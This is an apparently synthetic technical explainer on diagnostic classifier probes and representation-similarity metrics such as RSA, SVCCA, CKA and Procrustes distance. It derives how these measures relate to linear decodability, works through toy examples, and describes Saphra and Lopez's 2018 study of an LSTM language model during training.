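# Diagnostic Classifier Probes and Representation-Space Metrics for Tracking What Neural Networks Learn During Training

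## What probes and representation metrics measure

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these conversions, in many small steps until the output of the last layer fits the task. The training data do not specify what the layers in between, called hidden layers, should contain. Much research on neural networks examines what these layers contain after training. A smaller body of work examines them at intervals during training to find out the order in which a network learns things and how its internal workings change. Researchers call these changes the network's learning dynamics.

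Researchers use two main kinds of tools to track what a network learns during training. A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a small model trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the values in a hidden layer. A representation metric is a number computed from the arrangement of those values, such as their similarity to the values in the finished network. The two can give different results. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) followed a language model through training and found that probe accuracy barely changed while a similarity metric kept changing. They concluded that probes were ineffective for understanding learning dynamics. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what each tool measures.

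### Representations and checkpoints

A language model of the kind Saphra and Lopez studied predicts the next word of a text. When it processes the word "live" in the sentence "These cats live in that house", each hidden layer produces a vector of activations, one number per neuron. This vector is the layer's representation of the word in its context. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), stacks a layer's vectors for many inputs into a matrix $R$ with $N$ rows, one for each input, and $D$ columns, one for each neuron. For example, ten thousand words and a layer of 500 neurons give a 10,000 by 500 matrix. Every measure described below starts from this matrix.

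A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one point in training. The weights differ between checkpoints, so the same ten thousand words produce a different matrix each time, and researchers use this series of matrices to study learning dynamics. A single entry in a matrix means little, because no rule assigns a given neuron to a given job. Two networks that differ only in their random initial weights may spread the same information across their neurons quite differently. Probes and metrics both avoid this problem by treating the matrix as a whole.

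### How a probe works

For part of speech in a language model, the procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the network at one checkpoint, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run labelled text through it. For each word, store the activation vector of the chosen layer together with the correct part of speech ("verb" for "live" in the sentence above).
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector alone.
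4. Score the classifier on words held back from its training.
5. Load the next checkpoint and repeat, with a fresh classifier.

The curve of held-out scores over checkpoints is then the probe's account of when the layer came to encode part of speech. The usual classifier is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define it as

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

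where $h$ is the activation vector and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights. The term $Wh + b$ gives one score for each part of speech, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training selects the $W$ and $b$ that minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability on the correct label shrinks. This optimisation problem is convex, which means that it has no local minima in which training could get stuck. A poor score therefore points to the layer, or to a shortage of labelled data, more than to bad luck in fitting the probe.

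Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers. For a probe to work this way, no training signal may flow from it back into the network, since that signal would change the network to improve the probe's score. Probes also need to be tested on held-out data, because a wide layer gives a linear classifier so many weights that it can memorise its training labels. Its score on those examples would then be no evidence about the layer.

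Even with these precautions, probing performance depends jointly on the probe, the probing dataset, the original network and the data on which that network was trained, as Belinkov formalizes in *Probing Classifiers*. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the dependence on the probe explicit by defining a probe family, the set of functions from which the probe may come. Decodability therefore always means decodability by a probe of a stated kind. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's word representations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. With no limit on the probe, finding that information in the representations would tell us nothing new about the network, because the sentence already contains it.

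A limited probe measures how accessible information is, rather than how much is present. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a later layer can contain no information about the image that the layer before it lacked. Yet Alain and Bengio found that the error of their linear probes fell from 94% after the first of the network's 16 residual blocks to 31% after the last. The network had discarded information while putting what remained into a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio also found that the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network reduced probe error from 8% to 2%. A probe score is hard to interpret without a baseline, so researchers have devised several, including control tasks, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels.

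Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, whatever the context), and to 2016 work by Shi, Padhi and Knight on translation networks. Alain and Bengio arrived at the same idea for images the same year. The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), which extends a 2016 workshop paper. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one word at a time, to solve spelled-out sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)". The best network might have kept a running total, or it might have solved each bracket separately and stored the partial results until it needed them. These strategies imply different intermediate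 values after each word, so the researchers trained a linear probe to predict each set of values. On 5,000 expressions with nine numerals, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at only 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket results.

They reasoned that if a network computes or keeps track of some quantity, it should be possible to extract that quantity from its hidden states. This is plausible. They also inferred the converse, that if a quantity can be extracted, the network computes it, but this inference is much less secure.

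### Five representation metrics

Unlike probes, representation metrics do not use a trained classifier. In the formulas below, $R$ and $R'$ are two representations of the same $N$ inputs, such as those from one layer at two checkpoints.

**RSA.** Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addressed the problem of comparing brain recordings with computer models when nobody knows which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording. The way out is to compare pairs of inputs instead of units. For each representation one first builds an $N \times N$ matrix $S$ whose entries $S_{ij}$ give the similarity (or distance) between inputs $i$ and $j$. One then lists the entries below the diagonal as a vector $v(S)$ and compares the two lists:

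$$\mathrm{RSA}(R, R') = \mathrm{corr}\big(v(S),\, v(S')\big).$$

A high value means that words close together in one space also tend to be close together in the other. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that the matrix of distances captures which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

**SVCCA.** Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, designed their metric with learning dynamics in mind. They wanted a comparison cheap enough to run on every layer at every point in training. It has two stages. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which each representation varies most, and the method keeps just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance, on the view that the remainder is mostly noise. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then searches the two reduced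 representations $\tilde R$ and $\tilde R'$ for the pair of directions whose values correlate most strongly across the inputs, then for the next such pair, uncorrelated with those before it, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\, w_i'} \mathrm{corr}(\tilde R w_i,\, \tilde R' w_i'), \qquad \mathrm{SVCCA}(R, R') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i,$$

where $k$ is the number of directions kept in the smaller of the two. A value near 1 means that every direction kept in the smaller representation has a close linear counterpart in the other.

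**Linear CKA.** Centred kernel alignment entered the study of neural networks with Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. After subtracting from each column its mean, one computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\lVert R'^{\top} R \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top} R \rVert_F \; \lVert R'^{\top} R' \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the overlap between the two matrices of pairwise dot products, $RR^{\top}$ and $R'R'^{\top}$, so CKA is a close relative of RSA. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the two representations agree about which inputs resemble one another, with directions of large variance counting for more. That weighting is the main practical difference from CCA, which disregards the scale of directions altogether.

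**Procrustes distance.** This one measures what is left over after the best possible alignment:

$$d(R, R') = \min_{Q} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert R \rVert_F^2 + \lVert R' \rVert_F^2 - 2 \lVert R^{\top} R' \rVert_*}.$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along each of its main directions. A distance of zero means that one cloud of points is a rotation or reflection of the other. Researchers often centre both matrices and scale them to the same size first.

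**Effective rank.** The remaining metric needs only one representation. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, took it from work by Roy and Vetterli in 2007. With $\sigma_k$ for the singular values of $R$, and leaving out a tiny constant that they add for numerical stability,

$$\mathrm{RankMe}(R) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

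The effective rank is a soft count of the dimensions in use. If three singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 3. If one of the three makes up 80% of the total and the others 10% each, the effective rank drops to about 1.9, although the ordinary rank is still 3.

A small example shows how these measures behave. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the text has four words: the nouns "dog" and "newt" and the verbs "eat" and "yodel". At an early checkpoint, the layer represents both nouns as (1, 0) and both verbs as (−1, 0). By a later checkpoint, the second neuron has begun to separate common words from rare ones, so "dog" is at (1, 1), "newt" at (1, −1), "eat" at (−1, 1) and "yodel" at (−1, −1).

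| Measure | Early against later checkpoint | Result if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, noun or verb | 100% at both | 100% at both |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, Pearson correlation) | 0.50 | 1 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 2.00 | 0 |
| Effective rank | rises from 1 to 2 | stays at 1 |

The probe's result correctly stays flat because the distinction between nouns and verbs is as easy to decode as before. Four of the five metrics change. SVCCA stays the same because it averages over the directions of the smaller representation, and the single direction in use at the early checkpoint is preserved. A difference between a probe's result and a metric's therefore does not prove that either has failed, and one metric can show a change that another does not.

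### Reference, labels or neither

For studying learning, a metric's inputs matter more than its formula. Some metrics compare a representation with a reference, some compare it with labels, and some describe a single representation by itself.

The most common reference is the final checkpoint. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer during training with every layer at the end, and found that in image classifiers the layers nearest the input broadly settled into their final form first. Another reference is a second network trained from a different random start, which gives a rough idea of how much similarity to expect, at most, between separately trained networks. Effective rank needs no reference. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists several more such metrics, including estimates of intrinsic dimension and measures of how evenly the points spread out.

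Neither sort of metric identifies what a network has learned. Suppose the second neuron in the toy case had instead come to separate singular from plural, or words of Latin origin from the rest, again with two of the four words on each side. If the new division cut across nouns and verbs in the same way, every number in the table would be the same. The metrics show that the layer has acquired a second distinction of a certain size, but not what that distinction is. Comparing the layer with the final checkpoint does not help, because the checkpoint is also a matrix of unlabelled activations, so similarity to it shows how far the layer is from its final state without identifying what that state represents.

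The size of the change is also hard to interpret. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) point out that representational similarity has no general ground truth, so they had to build six tests, each with its own assumption about which networks should count as similar. One test requires a measure to distinguish networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on scrambled ones. A change in representation does not imply a change in behaviour. As the earlier survey explains, two networks can give the same outputs from dissimilar hidden layers. If the outputs differ, however, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Garrido and colleagues give a similar warning about effective rank. In their experiments on image networks trained without labels, a high rank was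 necessary for good performance on later tasks but did not guarantee it, and they advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same training method.

Labels let representation metrics measure specific properties. In RSA, for example, one can replace the second distance matrix with a matrix that has 0 where two words share a part of speech and 1 where they do not. A high score then means that nouns lie near nouns and verbs near verbs. Belinkov describes similar work, which compares representations with syntactic properties, as a kind of probing classifier without parameters. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to correlate the layers of an image classifier with its output score for each of several classes, and found that the layers became sensitive to fire engines earlier in the network than to dog breeds. Critical dimension, the smallest random projection in which classes remain linearly separable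 at least half the time, also depends on labels.

Even a label-based metric measures something different from a probe. In the toy case, RSA against the part-of-speech labels falls from 1.0 at the early checkpoint to 0.5 at the later one. It falls because the nouns have moved apart from one another along the new axis, which weakens the match with the labels, even though the nouns are no harder to tell from the verbs. Someone who saw only this metric might conclude that the layer was losing part-of-speech information.

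Saphra and Lopez used a method that falls between these categories. They trained a separate network to tag parts of speech, then computed SVCCA between its hidden layer and the language model's. This is formally a comparison with a reference, but the reference was learned from part-of-speech labels, so the score partly reflects part-of-speech information, along with whatever else the two networks have in common.

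### Decodable, arranged, used

Behind these choices lie three questions that are easy to run together:

- Is the property decodable from the representation?
- How is it arranged there?
- Does the network use it?

*Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) distinguishes what can be decoded from brain activity from how the representations are arranged, and the distinction also applies to artificial networks. A linear decoder tests whether one property at a time can be decoded, but it discards most of the arrangement. For instance, it does not show whether a few neurons carry the information or the whole population does. The full set of pairwise distances retains much more of the structure, though it also discards the roles of individual neurons. Part of speech might be perfectly decodable at two checkpoints, yet dominate the layer's arrangement at one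 and be a minor detail at the other. A saturated probe cannot show this change, which is roughly what happens in the toy case.

Neither probes nor representation metrics test whether a network uses the information in its activations. For Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, calling a pattern of activity a representation implies that downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. Harding (2023) makes this a formal criterion for language models, requiring that the system use the information its activations carry about a property to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this proposal. Belinkov calls the failure to test for use a main limitation of probing, since the researcher trains the probe separately from the network and the probe may rely on information that the network does not use.

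If the layer after the two-neuron layer gives zero weight to the first neuron, the model's predictions cannot depend on the distinction between nouns and verbs that this neuron carries. The probe would still score 100%, and all five metrics would keep the values in the table, because none of them takes the next layer's weights into account. To find out whether a model uses a distinction, a researcher has to change the activations along the direction that encodes it and see whether the output changes.

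## The mathematics linking geometry to what a probe can decode

Training a linear probe is closely related to comparing two matrices of similarities. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that CKA and CCA are both averages over linear probes, taken across all ways of labelling the inputs. The two metrics differ only in the penalty on the probes' weights. The proof takes a few lines and helps determine when a probe and a metric must agree and when they can differ.

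### A metric as an average over probes

Take a representation $R$ with $N$ rows, one per input, and subtract from each column its mean. A decoding target $z$ is a list of $N$ numbers, one per input. For a text of nouns and verbs it might be +1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. A linear readout applies weights $w$ to each activation vector and produces the list $Rw$. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights by solving

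$$\max_w \;\; \frac{1}{N}\, z^\top R w \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\, w^\top G\, w .$$

The first term rewards a readout that lines up with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix $G$ determines what it charges for. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights and, from them, the best readout:

$$w^* = \frac{1}{N}\, G^{-1} R^\top z, \qquad R w^* = K z, \qquad K = \frac{1}{N}\, R\, G^{-1} R^\top .$$

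The $N \times N$ matrix $K$ converts any target into the layer's best readout of that target. It depends on the layer and the penalty, but not on the target. A second representation $R'$ of the same inputs, perhaps from a later checkpoint, has its own matrix $K'$. For a single target, the inner product of the two readouts measures how well they agree:

$$\langle R w^*, R' w'^* \rangle = z^\top K K' z .$$

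To compare the layers as a whole, one averages this quantity over many targets. The average depends on the targets only through their covariance $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[z z^\top]$:

$$\mathbb{E}\, \langle R w^*, R' w'^* \rangle = \mathrm{Tr}(K\, \Sigma\, K') .$$

Suppose now that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so that a target's values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Tossing a coin to label each word would produce such targets. The average becomes $\mathrm{Tr}(KK')$, and dividing by the size of each matrix puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

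$$s(R, R') = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K K')}{\lVert K \rVert_F \, \lVert K' \rVert_F} .$$

### Which penalty gives which metric

If the penalty is on the size of the weights, $G = \lambda I$ for some constant $\lambda$. Then $K$ is $RR^\top$ divided by a constant, the constants cancel in $s$, and $s$ equals linear CKA.

If the penalty charges for a large output instead, $G$ is the covariance matrix $C = R^\top R / N$. Then $K = R(R^\top R)^{-1}R^\top$, the projection onto everything that a linear readout of the layer can produce. For two layers of equal width $D$, the score becomes

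$$s(R, R') = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \rho_i^2 ,$$

the mean squared canonical correlation. This is CCA, with squared correlations in place of the plain ones that SVCCA averages. When the widths differ, Kornblith and colleagues divide the sum by the smaller width.

The two penalties treat low-variance directions differently. A probe needs large weights to read a property from a low-variance direction. A weight penalty discourages large weights, so the optimal readout of that property stays weak and contributes little to the average. An output penalty depends only on the size of the probe's output, so low-variance directions count as much as high-variance ones. This explains why CKA, unlike CCA, weights directions by variance.

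Adding the penalties together, $G = C + \lambda I$, gives ridge regression, the standard form of penalised linear regression. In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) had already built a distance on ridge regression. They wanted a single number that would limit how far two networks' predictions could differ on any target of bounded size, whereas researchers who use probes normally have to pick the property by hand. With $\lambda = 0$, their distance reduces to a CCA distance.

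These results imply that the methods must agree in some cases. If a layer changes between checkpoints only by a rotation, a reflection or a uniform rescaling, $K$ changes by at most a constant factor under either penalty. CKA and CCA between the checkpoints are then 1, and the accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe stays the same for every property. Conversely, CKA is exactly 1 only if the two layers are related in this way. A CCA of 1 between layers of equal width means only that some invertible linear map turns one layer into the other. Such a map does not affect unpenalised probes but may change the results of penalised ones.

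Harvey and colleagues' proof covers regression readouts, whereas most probes are classifiers, and they leave the extension to classifiers for future work. The proof also fits and evaluates the readouts on the same inputs, with no held-out data. This explains a result that Kornblith and colleagues proved by other means, that any metric unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. An unpenalised readout from any such representation can reproduce any target on those inputs, so the metric cannot distinguish between the representations. Probes need held-out data because they can memorise their training inputs in the same way.

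### What Procrustes distance guarantees

Procrustes distance is not an average over probes, but it limits one. Centre both representations, scale them to unit size, and let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between them. Let $\delta^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert Rw^* - R'w'^* \rVert^2$ be the average squared gap between the two readouts, under a weight penalty with $\lambda$ set to each layer's total variance. For this case the bound of Harvey and colleagues reads

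$$\frac{P^4}{\mathcal{R}} \;\le\; \delta^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{\mathcal{R}} .$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the participation ratio of $K - K'$, the square of the sum of its singular values divided by the sum of their squares. It is a soft count, like effective rank, of the dimensions along which the two layers' readouts differ. Under this scaling, it is at least 2.

The right-hand inequality means that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average gap. Rearranging the left-hand inequality gives $P^2 \le \delta\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$, so a small average gap guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when $\mathcal{R}$ is low.

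Procrustes distance $P$ is a stricter measure than $\delta$, as a comparison of two completely uncorrelated layers shows. If each layer has a single active direction, $P^2$ takes its maximum of 2 and $\delta^2$ is also 2. If each layer instead has 50 equally strong directions, $P^2$ is still 2 and $\mathcal{R}$ is 100, but $\delta^2$ drops to 0.04. The layers are still completely uncorrelated, but each readout is much weaker because the same total variance is spread over 50 directions.

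### A layer with two coordinates

The simplest case in which a probe and a metric diverge has two neurons. The first carries $a \cdot y$, where $y$ is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The second carries $b \cdot u$, where $u$ is +1 for common words and −1 for rare ones, and $u$ and $y$ are uncorrelated. With $a = b = 1$, this is the later checkpoint of the four-word example.

Under a weight penalty, the layer's matrix $K$ is proportional to $a^2 yy^\top + b^2 uu^\top$. The label, treated as a one-neuron representation, has a $K$ proportional to $yy^\top$. The CKA between the layer and the label is therefore

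$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^4 + b^4}} .$$

| Measure | $a=0.1,\ b=1$ | $a=1,\ b=1$ | $a=3,\ b=1$ | $a=1,\ b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CKA with the label | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| CCA with the label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA with the label, keeping 99% of variance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge probe ($\lambda = 1$), variance explained | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

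The first three columns of numbers can be read as successive checkpoints, over which the part-of-speech signal grows thirtyfold and CKA rises from almost 0 to almost 1. Probe accuracy does not change, because a threshold at zero separates nouns from verbs however close to zero they lie. CCA stays at 1 for the same reason. The rise in CKA is consistent with the constant probe accuracy and CCA, because the label stayed equally decodable while its contribution to the layer's geometry changed.

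Unlike either of these, SVCCA jumps from 0 to 1 as $a$ rises from 0.1 to 0.11. At $a = 0.1$ the part-of-speech direction holds just under 1% of the variance, so the truncation step discards it. At $a = 0.11$ the direction holds 1.2% and is kept. A researcher plotting the layer's SVCCA score with the label over training would see a sudden transition, even though the layer had barely changed and CKA had risen only from 0.010 to 0.012.

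The part-of-speech signal is the same in the second and last columns, and only the frequency signal has grown. CKA with the label falls from 0.71 to 0.11, just as RSA against the labels fell in the four-word example when the frequency signal appeared.

The bottom row shows a probe whose score also reflects geometry. It is fitted by ridge regression and scored by the share of the label's variance that its output explains. The penalty shrinks the readout from $y$ to $\frac{a^2}{a^2+\lambda}\,y$, which lowers this score. The shrinkage doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on whether the sign is right. The ridge probe's score follows CKA closely over the first three columns. In the last column, however, it is 0.75, the same as in the second, because it depends on the strength of the label's direction and not on what else the layer contains.

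CKA with a label does carry a guarantee in one direction. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, proved that the classifier formed from the sign of $Ky$, which is the weight-penalised readout above, has an error rate of at most

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\Gamma},$$

where $\Gamma \ge 1$ grows if a few inputs have far larger similarities than the rest. In the two-neuron layer $\Gamma$ is 1. At $a = 3$ the theorem guarantees an error below 1%. At $a = 0.1$ it guarantees an error below 99%, which is worthless, and the true error is zero in both cases. High CKA with a label therefore establishes that a good linear classifier exists, while low CKA rules nothing out. In practice the two can still go together. Across the kernels that Cortes and colleagues tried on five datasets, alignment with the labels correlated with accuracy at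 between 0.94 and 0.998.

### Noise and saturation

Real layers are noisy, and with noise the probe's accuracy does depend on $a$, though it levels off as $a$ grows. If we add independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the first neuron and keep $b = 1$, the best classifier still uses a threshold at zero. Its accuracy is $\Phi(a)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. The squared canonical correlation becomes $a^2/(a^2+1)$ and CKA becomes $a^2/\sqrt{(a^2+1)^2+1}$.

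| Measure | $a=0.1$ | $a=1$ | $a=3$ | $a=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 54.0% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CKA with the label | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Squared CCA with the label | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rises by 30 points between $a = 0.1$ and $a = 1$. Between $a = 3$ and $a = 10$ the signal more than triples, but the probe has saturated and accuracy rises by only about a tenth of a point (some 13 words in a test set of 10,000). A flat accuracy curve near its ceiling therefore doesn't indicate whether a layer is still strengthening the property or has stopped changing.

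With noise, CCA is no longer constant. It doesn't depend on the scale of a direction, but it does depend on the direction's signal-to-noise ratio, and training can change either. It was constant in the noiseless table only because that ratio was infinite throughout. The noise also keeps SVCCA from discarding the first neuron at $a = 0.1$, because it raises the neuron's variance enough to avoid truncation even though the neuron carries almost no signal.

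### Sensitivity depends on invariance

The differences between the measures come from their invariances, the changes to a representation that leave a score as it was.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the same directions survive truncation |
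| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Procrustes distance after scaling | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

The first three columns of the noiseless table differ only by a stretch along one axis, which is an invertible linear map. Between the two-neuron layer at $a = 0.1$ and the same layer at $a = 3$, CCA is 1 and CKA is 0.12. Both measure geometry, but CCA, like the probe, is unaffected by the stretch, so the important distinction is whether a measure responds to scale.

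Raghu and colleagues wanted a similarity measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps, because the next layer can undo any such map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to scale. In the linear case, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, progresses fastest along the input directions with the largest variance. Distances between examples, which depend mainly on those directions, are also similar across networks trained from different random starts. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. Scale can be ignored when measuring what the next layer could read, but not when measuring what the layer makes prominent and what further training will probably build on first.

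Sensitivity to scale has its own drawback. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some of a representation's points a long way in one direction, while the rest stay put, can sharply reduce CKA between the old and new versions. This can happen even when the direction is chosen so that the same hyperplane still separates the two groups with the same margins. In the two-neuron layer with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, moving every noun far along the frequency axis reduces CKA to 0.11, though the old part-of-speech probe would still work without retraining.

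The moving group can be a single point. By the formula of Davari and colleagues, for 10,000 words and a layer of 500 neurons, moving one word's vector far enough from an initially average length can reduce CKA to about 0.002 or less. A sharp fall in CKA between checkpoints may therefore reflect a few unusual tokens.

No measure in the table responds to a rotation, so all of them can miss changes in the roles of individual neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested roughly this kind of change on a small digit-recognition network. They added a training term that pushed hidden neurons to specialise in particular digits and compared 20 such networks with 20 ordinary ones. Accuracy stayed near 98.5%. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score showed no significant difference between the groups, but a measure based on how the neurons' response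 profiles cluster fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks also performed somewhat worse on blurred images.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) suggests that the choice of metric matters little when networks solve a hard enough task with no more units than they need. If two such networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, they must also meet the stricter standard of matching neuron by neuron at the earlier layer.

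The result is of little use for studying learning dynamics because it applies to minimal solutions, and a half-trained checkpoint is not one. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the theorem also allows each matched neuron to have its own scale. These differences in scale are enough to lower CKA from 1 to 0.12 in the two-neuron layer.

### Similarity relative to a family of predictors

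If the answer depends on which differences one agrees to ignore, a natural step is to make that agreement part of the definition. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, do this with a quantity from earlier work on limited predictors. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that a representation $R$ carries about a property $Y$ is

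$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach, without the representation in the first term and with it in the second. A probe's held-out cross-entropy estimates the second term, so this is already the natural way to report a probing result.

Almudévar and Ortega also treat metrics in these terms. To compare two layers, they find the map in $\mathcal{V}$ that best reconstructs one from the other, record the share of variance it recovers, repeat in the opposite direction and keep the lower figure. Adding maps to the family can raise the score but never lower it, so whether a layer counts as changed depends on the family chosen. For the noiseless two-neuron layer at $a = 0.1$ and $a = 3$, the score is 1 if the family contains all linear maps and 0.17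 if it contains only rotations with uniform scaling.

Almudévar and Ortega also tested whether the standard metrics behave like members of this scheme, using 58 image classifiers and 12,459 comparisons between layers. In the fully connected networks, the reconstruction score for rotations with scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, 91% in RSA and 65% in SVCCA. They attribute SVCCA's weaker fit to its truncation step. The evidence covers only image classifiers, none of them transformers (the architecture behind current language models), and they describe the standard metrics as empirical proxies rather than strict estimators.

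The scheme also places probes and metrics in one hierarchy. Two layers are functionally similar for a property if neither has usable information about it that the other lacks. Replacing the property with the whole input gives representational similarity. Under suitable conditions on the family, perfect representational similarity implies functional similarity for every property computed from the input, but functional similarity for one property implies little about the others. In the experiments, pairs of layers often supported nearly equal accuracy despite low reconstruction scores. A probe curve that stays flat while a metric changes shows the same pattern.

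### What an average over all targets hides

Similar representations are guaranteed to support the same function only when the similarity is perfect, which it never is between checkpoints. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, one of which carries part of speech, and by the next checkpoint that neuron no longer activates. A part-of-speech probe falls from 100% accuracy to chance, but CKA between the checkpoints is 0.995 and the reconstruction score of Almudévar and Ortega is 0.99. CCA is 1, because every remaining direction has a perfect counterpart in the earlier checkpoint.

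The derivation explains this result. When $\Sigma$ is the identity, the average weights all labellings of the words equally, and nearly all of them are arbitrary. Part of speech is one of a vast number of targets. Losing the direction that encodes it removes one of 100 equal contributions to the score, and a lower-variance direction would have contributed even less to CKA. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found the same effect in the language model BERT, where deleting 97% of a layer's principal components lowered a sentiment probe's accuracy from 80% to 63% but barely changed CKA.

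Leaving out the normalisation helps a little. With its penalty near zero, the GULP distance is 1 in the silent-neuron case. It bounds the gap for every target of bounded size, so this value is consistent with one property having vanished. But the distance would reach about 14 for two such layers with nothing in common, so a value of 1 would look small.

Harvey and colleagues consider replacing the average over targets with the best or worst case, which they obtain from the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac{1}{2}(KK' + K'K)$. The worst case can't show whether a property has been lost when there are more inputs than neurons in the two layers combined, because some target is then always undecodable from both layers and the worst case can never rise above zero.

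The remaining option is to change $\Sigma$. Harvey and colleagues sketch how to draw targets that vary smoothly, so that similar inputs tend to receive similar values. This removes many of the arbitrary labellings. At the extreme, $\Sigma = yy^\top$ puts all the weight on one property and gives the single-target agreement $y^\top K K' y$. This agreement correctly drops to zero in the silent-neuron case, but computing it requires the same labels as a probe.

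## The first direct comparison: a language model followed through training in 2018

Saphra and Lopez compared a language model's layers with those of separately trained taggers, and also ran ordinary probes on the language model. The study appeared as a preprint in November 2018 and at the NAACL conference in June 2019. They describe it as the first work on the learning dynamics of neural language models. It also began the case against using probes to study learning.

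### The language model and the taggers

The language model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of recurrent network. Its embedding layer gave each word one fixed vector. Two recurrent layers combined that vector with a memory of the preceding words, and an output layer turned the result into a prediction of the next word. Saphra and Lopez trained the model for 50 epochs, or complete passes through the training text, on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Each update used 40 sequences of 35 tokens. Whenever the loss on validation text rose, they cut the step size to a quarter of its previous value. They took measurements after each epoch.

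The taggers were also LSTMs, but with one recurrent layer, because a second layer made them worse at predicting topic with the labelled data available. They learned five sets of labels: coarse and fine parts of speech, two sets of semantic tags, and topic. Semantic tags draw distinctions that parts of speech miss. For example, a comma gets one tag when it joins items in a list and another when it marks an apposition. For topic, Saphra and Lopez labelled every word in the 100 longest Wikipedia articles with the article it came from.

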